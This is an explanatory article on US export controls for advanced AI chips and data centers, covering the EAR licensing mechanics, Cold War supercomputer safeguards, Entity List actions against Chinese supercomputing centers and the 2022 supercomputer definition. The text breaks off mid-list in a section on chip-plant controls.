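# US Export Controls on AI Data Centers: From the 2022 Supercomputer Rule to Data-Center Authorization

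## Which legal tools decide where AI chips may go?

US export controls on AI data centers govern which computing sites abroad may receive advanced AI chips and which customers those sites may run them for. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, meaning items with both civilian and military uses, from machine tools to encryption software.

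AI chips got their own entry in those regulations in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified this by citing China's use of advanced computing in military planning, in the design of nuclear weapons and missiles, and in surveillance of its own citizens. Under the 2022 rule, an exporter needed a license if a chip matched a performance specification and the buyer was in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, requires a license for chips bound for a data center anywhere in the world if that data center supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Exporters now have to check where a chip will run and who will use it, as well as the chip's specifications.

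The 2022 and 2026 rules overlap. The 2022 rule already had a provision on supercomputers, the 2026 rule still starts from a list of chips, and both use the same small set of legal tools.

### How an export license works

A license is BIS's permission for an export or another regulated activity. Many exports don't need a license, and the exporter has to work out whether a particular export does.

An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR." This covers items in the United States, items of US origin wherever they are now, and certain classes of foreign-made goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets this scope, distinguishes being subject to the EAR from needing a license, since many items that are subject to the EAR can be exported without one. The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a code.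 AI chips fall under 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Computers containing such chips fall under 4A090. Finally, the exporter checks the destination, recipient and intended use against the license requirements elsewhere in the EAR.

If a license requirement applies, the shipment may still qualify for a license exception, a standing authorization that permits exports under stated conditions without an application. Between 2024 and 2026 a data center could also seek approval in advance as a validated end-user. Otherwise the exporter applies to BIS, and the odds of approval depend heavily on the review policy BIS has attached to the requirement. That policy may be a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome, a presumption of approval, or case-by-case review, which has no default. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set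 a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for China and other arms-embargoed countries. It set a presumption of approval for the other destinations that needed a license, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of the embargoed countries.

The EAR may require permission for three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. Shipping a server from California to Singapore is an export, sending it on to Malaysia is a reexport, and then selling it to another company within Malaysia is an in-country transfer. A shipment that only passes through Singapore on its way to China counts as an export to China, so routing it that way does not legally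 avoid the controls on exports to China.

In-country transfers are especially important for data centers because they can occur without anything moving. An operator who leaves a server in its rack but puts it to a different end use may need BIS's permission. The November 2026 rule relies on this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can come under a new authorization requirement if the use of their computing capacity changes. BIS can also control hardware after delivery through software keys. A key that allows a customer to use a machine carries the same classification as the machine. If BIS imposes a new license requirement on that customer, the next key needs a license even though the machine arrived lawfully.

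None of the three definitions mentions a customer who logs in from another country to use a chip that stays where it is.

### Item, destination, end user, end use

Four features of a transaction can trigger a license requirement, often in combination:

- The item: a chip that meets the 3A090 specification falls under the 2022 controls, while an ordinary laptop processor does not.
- The destination: under the October 2022 rule that chip needed a license for China but not for Germany.
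- The end user: a supplier needs a license to sell specified goods to an organization on the Entity List, BIS's list of named parties, such as the four Chinese bodies it added in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed served nuclear explosive work.
- The end use: a listed component that a Chinese factory could otherwise buy freely needs a license if it will go into a supercomputer in China.

Some license requirements combine destination and user tests. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that, just before the November 2026 rule, advanced chips needed a license for about 40 countries. They also needed one anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A Chinese cloud company therefore could not avoid the control by building outside those 40 or so countries. The headquarters test depends on the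 user's identity but doesn't require a list of names.

Some triggers are harder for a seller to check than others. The maker of a chip knows its performance, the shipping papers give the destination, and anyone can search the Entity List. Finding out where a company's ultimate parent is based takes more research. End use is harder still to establish, because it depends on what someone else will do with the chip after the sale, possibly years later. As controls shift from the chip to the site and its customers, they increasingly depend on facts that the exporter does not have.

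### What counts as knowledge

End-use controls therefore usually apply only when a party has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, knowledge includes certainty or near-certainty that a circumstance exists or will occur. It also includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence." BIS may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. NYU Compliance & Enforcement describes the high-probability standard as an equal alternative to actual knowledge, so a seller who suspects a forbidden use and deliberately avoids confirming it cannot use ignorance as a defense.

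The definition of "knowledge" sets no numerical threshold for "high probability." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed to replace "high probability" with "more likely than not" and to add a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made the test easier for the government to meet. As of August 2026, the definition still uses "high probability." A supplier who thinks a diversion is slightly more likely than not can probably still argue that it lacked knowledge, but relying on that argument would be risky.

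In practice, many decisions depend on "red flags," BIS's term for warning signs that an exporter has to resolve before going ahead. Under the November 2026 rule, it is a red flag if a data center cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers. BIS can also settle the matter by telling a company directly that its transaction requires a license. Some of these notices may be oral at first, with written confirmation within two working days.

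BIS acknowledged in 2022 that controls are weaker when they depend on what a supplier knows. China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian industry and the defense sector, which makes it harder for a supplier to tell which goods will serve a restricted use. BIS responded by requiring a license for some support that US persons give to advanced chip production in China, even when the person cannot determine the precise end use.

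### Why US law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is an American company, but the factories that make its most advanced chips are largely in Taiwan. A chip can go from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States.

One older test for US jurisdiction is based on a product's content. A foreign-made product is generally subject to the EAR if controlled US parts or software make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. This test suits machines built from American components but works poorly for chips, because their main link to the US is the technology used to design and make them, and little of that is imported as parts.

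The foreign direct product rule looks at how the thing was made. A foreign-made item can be subject to the EAR in either of two ways:

- It is the direct product of specified technology or software subject to US control, for instance chip-design software.
- It comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software, or from a plant with a "major component" of that kind. A major component is any piece of equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts.

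The second route is very wide. A Taiwanese foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, needs hundreds of machines, and one essential machine derived from the specified American technology is enough to meet the test. The rule applies in Taiwan because advanced chipmaking there depends on American tools and software, not because the rule singles Taiwan out. A chip made entirely without those tools and software would fall outside it.

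Each of the several foreign direct product rules adds a second condition about where the item is going, who will receive it or what it will do. The 2022 rule created one for advanced computing items and another for supercomputers, and it widened a third for certain organizations on the Entity List. The supercomputer rule covers far more products than AI chips, but only where someone has knowledge that the product will serve a supercomputer in China or Macau, so knowledge helps determine whether US law applies to the product. An item that meets both conditions is subject to the EAR, but the exporter still has to check the item, destination, end user and end use to see whether a license is required. If a license requirement applies, the direct shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia needs permission as a reexport.

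### Country Group D:5

The EAR sort countries into lettered and numbered groups, and a country may belong to several. Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, matters most for AI chips. It contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, Belarus, Cuba, Haiti, Lebanon and Nicaragua among them. Few of these countries are plausible sites for frontier AI training, and China is the main target. The chip rules usually name Macau separately, while Hong Kong counts as part of China for export control purposes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

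The 2023 rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips to country groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5, but left out any country that also belonged to A:5 or A:6, which contain US allies and partners. The headquarters test also uses D:5, so a company headquartered in a D:5 country keeps that status even when its data center is in Europe or Southeast Asia.

### How BIS measures computing power

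To set limits on chips and on whole facilities, BIS needs a unit. Total processing performance (TPP) is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation, the step that neural networks repeat most, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Most chips can work at several bit lengths, and TPP is the highest result among them.

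Chip makers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so their advertised teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) already include the factor of 2. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, is commonly quoted at about 989 teraflops at 16 bits, which is its "dense" rate. Advertisements often give a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many zeros, but TPP is calculated from the dense rate.

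989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800 TPP

The H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but each operation is half as long, so the score hardly changes. Multiplying by bit length keeps a designer from changing the score much just by switching to shorter numbers.

TechCrunch, as The Vanguard USA reports, equated 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, close to the 758 that a score of 15,824 per chip gives. The same report gives the same count for the H200, a later Nvidia chip with more and faster memory. TPP measures arithmetic and leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter a good deal for running a large model. BIS adds the scores of a group of chips to get an aggregate TPP, so 10,000 H100s come to about 158 million.

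Training the most advanced AI models takes large clusters of chips, as Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) notes. A single chip would take too long, and the chips must exchange partial results so often that developers put them at one site or a few sites, connected by very fast links. Such a facility is expensive, hard to hide and dependent on a steady supply of controlled hardware, which makes it a possible point of control.

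## How were supercomputer sites controlled before 2022?

The United States imposed controls on individual computing sites long before anyone trained large AI models. In the 1980s, its main worry was nuclear weapons. A supercomputer was then a single very fast machine from one of a handful of American and Japanese makers, and it could help design a nuclear warhead or a missile as well as forecast the weather. When the buyer was not in a close US ally, Washington allowed the sale only under rules about who could use the machine and for what.

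A buyer who disliked the conditions could turn to a Japanese supplier, so the US needed Japan to impose similar ones. The two governments agreed on ground rules in November 1986, while their companies were competing for an Indian order, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The US soon complained that Japan was not following them. In June 1991 the two countries concluded broader consultations, and the White House announced the result in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991). Under the new rules, a supercomputer was any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Buyers in countries of proliferation concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had to accept strict safeguards, and the US and Japan would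 consult each other before each export to these countries.

A single H100 chip performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second. That is more than 100,000 times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer, though the two performance measures aren't identical.

### The Cray in New Delhi

India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor reported that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, compared with more than 150 hours on less powerful computers. But India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and the Soviet Union was its main arms supplier. US officials feared that the technology would leak to Moscow or that India would use the machine for defense work, possibly against Pakistan.

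After a year of deadlock, US and Indian negotiators reached a tentative deal in December 1986 on safeguards for a $15 million supercomputer. The terms were secret, but observers widely believed that the US had dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and be allowed to make surprise inspections. India had objected to both demands as infringements of its sovereignty.

The two sides also had to agree on how large a machine India would get. In November 1987 K. Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the US would release the Cray XMP-14 but not the higher-capacity XMP-24, although the two models had identical processors. The Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1988) dates the contract with Cray Research, the American manufacturer, to May 5, 1988. NCMRWF, the government forecasting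 center that received the machine, says it had one processor and four million words of memory and was dedicated on March 25, 1989.

The safeguards in force at the center look stricter than the reported 1986 compromise. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the US kept the machine under its direct security until 1994 and blocked its use in space and nuclear research. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) recounts a May 1992 Indian press report that the center turned away engineers who wanted the computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray Research, which had another machine to sell to India at the time, cited the refusal as proof that safeguards worked. One publicized refusal is little evidence of whether other misuse went undetected, but it does show that a site rule stopped a military user in the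 buyer's own country.

Cray built the other machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, at a price of $10 million, but never delivered it. US agencies then argued for two years over how to keep it from being used for nuclear and missile work, and India gave up in December 1992. By then the Indian government had spent about as much developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest Param sold for $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, though far weaker than Cray's best models. India could use the Param for nuclear work or sell it to anyone.

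A US Chamber of Commerce official called the affair a "horror story" for both trade and nonproliferation. Gary Milhollin directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that opposed such exports. He thought India's need to build its own machine vindicated US policy. Both were partly right, because the refusal denied India the best hardware but also left the US without the say over use that it had in New Delhi.

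### What a security safeguard plan required

The buyer accepted these conditions by signing a security safeguard plan. In the mid-1990s American and Japanese makers needed a license and such a plan for any machine that could perform 1.5 billion operations per second, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the standard terms, in wording that dates from after a 2006 revision:

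- **Use.** The buyer could run only the activities that BIS had approved. The plan ruled out work on nuclear explosives, on missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and on plants for chemical or biological weapons.
- **Site.** The buyer had to keep the computer in a secure facility with round-the-clock monitoring, and could not transfer or upgrade it without BIS's permission.
- **Users and programs.** Security staff had to vet every user, control passwords, inspect programs as necessary and remove any that broke the license conditions.
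- **Records.** Software had to log usage, and the buyer had to keep at least two years of logs for BIS to review.
- **Inspection.** The buyer had to admit US officials at short notice and let them analyze the programs run on the machine, the logs and the list of users.

The plan also prohibited "remote computational access" unless BIS authorized it. Computational access meant the ability to create, load or execute a program, but not to retrieve stored data or send transactions to an approved program. An engineer in another city therefore needed authorization to run his own code on a machine that a bank could freely use to serve its customers. BIS could use a license condition in this way to restrict remote users, whom the EAR's basic definitions do not cover.

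In practice, BIS required only a certification from most commercial buyers and kept the stricter terms for riskier users and more powerful machines.

Officials disagreed about whether safeguards could work at a site with many users. When US agencies considered selling Israel a Cray supercomputer and some smaller machines for universities, Cray argued that a weapons designer would not want to expose data and software on an open network. The Department of Energy came to support the Cray sale but opposed the smaller machines, reasoning that misuse of in-house computers was less likely to be detected. One official who opposed the Cray sale told the Wisconsin Project that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access" (*Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*).

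### Why the thresholds kept rising

A license requirement for supercomputers needs a performance level at which it begins, and computers kept outgrowing each level that officials chose. The threshold rose from 195 Mtops in 1991 to 1,500 by the middle of the decade. In January 1996 the Clinton administration lifted it to 2,000 for most exports and sorted countries into four tiers:

| Tier | Countries | License needed for |
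|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | No machines |
| 2 | Countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Machines above 10,000 Mtops |
| 3 | Russia, China and others of concern | Machines above 7,000 Mtops for civilian users, and from 2,000 Mtops for military or weapons-related users |
| 4 | Countries the US linked to terrorism | Exports essentially prohibited |

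The administration relied heavily on a 1995 Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were already too widespread to control, and that machines of up to 7,000 Mtops would be by 1997. Makers sold such machines openly and in large numbers, and often lost track of them when owners replaced them after about two years. Buyers could also add processors to a machine, or link many cheap computers into a cluster, without the maker's help or knowledge.

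The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study offered no empirical evidence for its claim that the machines were uncontrollable, and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. The administration had done no threat analysis either. GAO's market survey suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 Mtops elsewhere without restrictions, because Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. An Energy Department study, finished two and a half years after the decision, concluded that high-performance computers would help China's nuclear program most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. A new nuclear state with simple designs could manage with personal computers.

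GAO's criticism of the 1996 decision seems fair, but the technology soon made any threshold near 2,000 Mtops unworkable. In a review from around 1999, the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) expected tens of thousands of 2,000-Mtops systems to be on sale within months, and single chips above that level by early 2000. The US Department of Commerce itself saw "a decreasing probability that U.S. export controls will achieve their desired objective."

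With each increase, the government reviewed fewer sales. GAO counted 395 computer export licenses in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a Russian or Chinese buyer was civilian, sometimes without information that only the government had. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

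Congress responded by requiring exporters to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 Mtops to a tier 3 country, and the Commerce Department to check every such computer after delivery. These checks could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but not how its owner used it. GAO also reported that some governments, including China's, had not allowed the checks.

In April 2006 BIS replaced Mtops with a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006):

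APP = sum over all processors of (weight × 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. BIS expressed the result in weighted teraflops. At first, it required reports after delivery for licensed sales of computers above 0.75 weighted teraflops to tier 3 countries. A computer with non-vector processors reached that level at 2.5 teraflops (0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75).

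The same rule removed the section of the EAR on high performance computers, but BIS moved the security plan requirement to the instructions for license applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required a plan in August 2026 from anyone applying to send a high performance computer to a tier 3 country. The safeguards lapsed largely without being repealed, because they depended on a license application and rising thresholds left fewer machines that needed a license. A buyer could also assemble a supercomputer from chips on open sale, and since no supplier had exported a supercomputer, nobody had to sign a plan.

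### Naming Chinese supercomputing centers

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university in Changsha, used American processors in the TianHe-1A and the TianHe-2, the latter of which ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer in early 2015. On February 18, 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put NUDT on the Entity List, together with the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, which housed the machines. BIS explained in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) that NUDT had built the two computers with US-origin "multicores, boards, and (co)processors," and that the US government believed the computers were used in nuclear explosive activities.

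From then on, the four organizations needed a license for every item subject to the EAR, even ordinary ones, and could not use license exceptions. BIS reviewed applications case by case, whereas the same notice set a presumption of denial for seven alleged supporters of the Haqqani Network, a militant group. According to galazxynews' *Four Chinese Supercomputing Orgs Named* (2015), trade journalists noticed the listing only in April, after a report citing one unnamed source described a ban on Intel's Xeon processors for Chinese supercomputers.

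China kept building faster machines despite the listing. In June 2016 the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, which was not on the list, took first place in the world ranking with the Sunway TaihuLight. It ran on Chinese-designed processors and scored 93 petaflops, nearly three times the TianHe-2's result. NUDT later upgraded the TianHe-2, replacing Intel's accelerator chip with one of its own design. The listing probably sped up the move to domestic processors but can't have started it, because a center in Jinan had been running a supercomputer on Chinese Sunway chips since 2011. As with the Param, the US lost influence over machines that no longer depended on US parts.

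NUDT also kept buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) reports that it had procured items under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, from four addresses missing from its entry. The name did little to hide the buyer, since "guofang keji" is Chinese for "national defense science and technology" and all four addresses were in Changsha. BIS added the name and addresses to the entry in June 2019, and the revised entry carried a presumption of denial.

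The June 2019 notice named five more organizations, for reasons that turned on military links and ownership:

- Sugon, a maker of supercomputers, had publicly acknowledged military uses and users of its machines.
- The Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology belonged to a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff.
- Higon and two chip companies in Chengdu in which it held stakes posed a significant risk because Sugon was Higon's majority owner.

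BIS noted that Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT led China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations per second. One of the Chengdu companies designed x86 processors using technology that the American chip maker AMD had licensed to a joint venture in 2016. The listing could block further American help, but the designs already in Chengdu would remain there.

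In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four more national supercomputing centers to the Entity List, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with three organizations behind China's domestic processors, Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) says all seven had procured US-origin items for activities that supported China's military actors, its military modernization and/or its weapons of mass destruction programs. Unlike the 2015 notice, it does not identify any machine or component. License applications for all seven faced a presumption of denial.

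BIS added the chip designers to the Entity List to try to restrict the substitute chips that Chinese supercomputer builders had turned to. But an Entity List entry restricts only items subject to the EAR, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted of the 2019 listings. In 2021 the foreign direct product rule for listed organizations still applied only to Huawei and its affiliates, so a foundry in Taiwan could generally make chips for Phytium without a US license.

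A listing also applies only to the organization it names. To add one, a committee from several US departments must find specific facts about that organization and approve the entry by majority vote. BIS publishes additions without warning, because a target that knew in advance could stockpile goods or create new aliases and addresses. A listed organization could still create new aliases and addresses afterwards, as NUDT did. A site that the committee had not yet considered could keep buying. The Wuxi center had the world's fastest computer in 2016, and until April 2021 American suppliers could sell it ordinary components without a license, unless they knew of a forbidden use such as nuclear weapons work. In October 2022 BIS added a control on supercomputers anywhere in China, whether or not their operators were on the list.

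## How far did the 2022 rules move from chips to facilities?

The rule BIS released on October 7, 2022 controlled AI chips and, separately, the supercomputers China was building. Exporters needed a license to send even one advanced AI chip to China, whatever its intended use. A new section of the EAR, 744.23, also required a license for far more ordinary chips and computers if the supplier knew they would go into a supercomputer there. This section applied to the supplier of each part, so buyers no longer escaped control by assembling their own supercomputers.

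One commenter on the rule objected that China's military systems mostly rely on older, Chinese-made chips, which US controls would barely affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this for some weapons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), but answered that China needed advanced chips for its most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help design them.

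The chip and supercomputer provisions took effect on October 21, two weeks after their release. BIS consulted its industry advisory committees but published no draft for public comment. It later argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

### What section 744.23 controlled

In the October rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security limited the supercomputer control to two groups of goods:

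- **Chips** under six entries of the Commerce Control List, which range from high-performance electronics (3A001) to common processors (3A991) and chips with encryption functions (5A002 and 5A992).
- **Computers, electronic assemblies and components** under a similar set of entries, from high-performance computers (4A003) down to ordinary ones (4A994).

Many of these goods normally went to China without a license. BIS controlled items under 3A991 and 4A994 only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters generally needed a license to ship them to Iran, North Korea and Syria. Advanced AI chips are not on the list, presumably because they already needed a license for China. Transformers, cooling plants and software are also not on it, although every supercomputer needs them.

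The control applied to goods for the development, production, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of a supercomputer, and to goods for any component that would go into one. Elsewhere in the EAR, "use" means the last six activities together, so a rule that controls only "use" might not apply to someone who supplies only a repair. Section 744.23 lists each activity separately, so goods for a repair alone were covered. A center that had bought its computer lawfully could therefore lose its supply of spare parts.

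For the control to apply, the supercomputer had to be in China or on its way there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Macau in January 2023, according to its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), and extended the control to the rest of Country Group D:5 in October 2023. The owner's nationality made no difference, so the control applied to an American company's supercomputer in Shanghai but not to a Chinese company's in Malaysia, even if engineers in Beijing used the Malaysian machine over the internet.

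For the rule to apply, the supplier also had to have knowledge of the use when it shipped the goods. A company that received an order from a national supercomputing center would almost certainly know the purpose, but one that sold through a distributor might not know who would end up with the goods. BIS called it good practice to ask the distributor. If the distributor had no customer yet, the supplier could seek a written statement that the distributor understood section 744.23 and would either report the final use later or apply for any license itself. Even a supplier that knew the final customer might not know how fast the finished system would be or how much space it would fill, especially if it sold only a small share of the parts.

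BIS could remove this uncertainty by telling a supplier that sales to a particular customer needed a license because of an unacceptable risk that the goods would end up in a supercomputer. Such a notice could cover any item subject to the EAR, including items outside the two groups above.

No license exception was available, even for replacement parts. Exporters can often use an exception to send such parts for equipment they shipped lawfully, and BIS gave the example of a 3A001 part that would normally qualify. If the part was for a supercomputer in China, however, the exporter had to apply for a license and overcome a presumption of denial. BIS instead reviewed applications case by case for American and allied companies that ran advanced chip plants in China, but the regulation did not extend this treatment to those running supercomputers there.

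BIS expected the supercomputer control to bring in five license applications a year, compared with 1,600 for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. The gap suggests that BIS expected the chip control to affect far more trade. It doesn't prove that the supercomputer control was weak, since a presumption of denial discourages people from applying.

### Parts made outside the United States

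BIS noted in the October rule that many supercomputer parts that depend on US technology are made in other countries. The supercomputer foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(i) of the EAR, gave the US jurisdiction over those parts when they were meant for a supercomputer in China.

Take a foundry in Taiwan that makes a server processor for a Chinese designer, and suppose that the processor is too slow to count as an advanced AI chip. US law would apply as follows:

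1. The foundry has at least one essential machine that derives from specified US technology, so the processor passes the product test.
2. The foundry knows that the processor will go into a supercomputer in Jinan. This satisfies the test of country and end use, and the processor becomes subject to the EAR.
3. The processor falls under 3A991, which is among the entries in section 744.23, so the foundry needs a license to ship it.
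4. BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

If the foundry instead believed the processor would go into an office server, step 2 would fail. The foundry could then ship it without asking BIS, unless another rule applied.

The companion rule for advanced computing items, by contrast, covered a foreign-made chip only if it matched the performance of an advanced AI chip. Knowing that the chip was going to China was then enough for the rule to apply.

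BIS wrote that a foreign-made item covered by the supercomputer foreign direct product rule should also need a license under section 744.23, because the two provisions generally had the same scope. But that rule covers any foreign-made item that passes the technology test, while section 744.23 covers only chips, computers, assemblies and components under the listed entries. A foreign-made part outside those entries could therefore be subject to the EAR without needing a license under section 744.23, unless BIS had sent the supplier a notice.

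### When is a group of computers a supercomputer?

The October rule defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. Because the rule uses theoretical capacity rather than benchmark scores, the Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi meets the capacity threshold. It scored 93 petaflops on a benchmark, but its theoretical peak is about 125 petaflops at 64 bits.

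BIS derived the volume from a rack, the tall frame that holds servers:

4 × 4 × 6.5 feet = 104 cubic feet

400 × 104 = 41,600 cubic feet

Four hundred such racks take up 6,400 square feet of floor, the area of an 80-by-80-foot room. The volume can include empty space between racks and extend over adjacent floors of a building.

The number of AI chips needed to reach the threshold depends on which of a chip's circuits one counts. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and its successor the H100 have general-purpose circuits, and also tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers much faster. Using Nvidia's published peak rates, and the faster version of the H100, the numbers are roughly:

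| Test | A100 rate (teraflops) | A100s needed | H100 rate (teraflops) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 petaflops at 32 bits | 19.5 | 10,300 | 67 | 3,000 |
| 100 petaflops at 64 bits, general-purpose circuits | 9.7 | 10,300 | 34 | 2,900 |
| 100 petaflops at 64 bits, tensor cores | 19.5 | 5,100 | 67 | 1,500 |

A system needs to meet only one of the tests. Since the definition refers to maximum capacity, a careful supplier would have included tensor-core performance and treated about 1,500 H100s as a supercomputer. A Chinese buyer already needed a license for even one A100 or H100, so the thresholds mattered for all the other parts of a cluster, and for clusters of chips that China already had or could still buy.

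The volume limit makes this a test of density as well as speed. If an operator placed one standard eight-H100 server in every third rack-sized space, 41,600 cubic feet would contain about 1,070 H100s, with a capacity of about 71 petaflops at 64 bits. On a literal reading, a site built this way would never count as a supercomputer, however large it grew. The operator would have to pay for much empty floor space and longer cables, and BIS might well have objected to such an obvious workaround.

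BIS already had a control based on the combined performance of many processors. Entry 4A003 covered computers above 29 weighted teraflops, a measure BIS adopted in 2006. With the weight of 0.3 for non-vector processors, the supercomputer definition's threshold of 100 petaflops equals 30,000 weighted teraflops, about a thousand times as high. Unlike entry 4A003, which applied to an exported computer, the supercomputer definition applied to whatever the buyer had assembled from any number of suppliers.

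### Why the definition fits AI poorly

Simulations of a nuclear explosion or the air flow around a missile calculate each step from the result of the previous one. Small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps, so scientists often use 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits, compared with about seven for 32-bit numbers.

AI training needs much less precision. A model learns through a great many small, approximate corrections, so developers do most of the multiplication with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Chip designers have responded by making chips much faster at 16 bits than at 32. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 16 times its 32-bit rate, and an H100 performs 989 trillion, about 15 times its 32-bit rate. Either 10,300 A100s or 3,000 H100s can deliver about 3,000 petaflops of 16-bit work, none of which counts toward the definition.

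A designer could therefore make a chip with slow 32-bit and 64-bit circuits and fast 16-bit ones. If these chips had a tenth of the H100's 32-bit and 64-bit speeds, a site could hold almost 15,000 of them before it met the rule's definition of a supercomputer, and the site would probably lose little speed in AI training. The chip control in the same rule was a better measure of AI capability than the facility test because it also counted 16-bit speed. BIS multiplied a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, so the A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800.

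It was also debatable which commercial data centers the definition covered, since it doesn't mention who owns a system or what it is for. An explanatory note describes a typical supercomputer as many racks containing thousands of "closely coupled" cores, suitable for demanding tasks such as scientific and engineering work. A company's AI training cluster fits that description because its chips work together on one model, but a building where hundreds of customers rent unconnected servers fits it poorly, even if the servers' combined speed is far above the threshold.

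The Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQs did not settle whether the rules covered large AI clusters. The January 2023 FAQs include no questions about supercomputers or data centers. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), published that December, the questions on section 744.23 concern chip plants and their equipment. A prudent supplier would have assumed that the rules covered a large AI cluster in China, whoever owned it.

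### The stricter rule for chip plants

Section 744.23 also had a part on factories that make advanced chips, and there BIS controlled the site much more tightly. A supplier needed a license for any item subject to the EAR, however basic, if it knew that the item would help develop or produce chips at an advanced plant in China. The plant counted as advanced if it made any of these:

- logic chips, which do the calculating in processors, at the 16/14-nanometer generation or beyond, or with transistors that are not flat
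- NAND memory, used for storage, with 128 or more layers
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers or less

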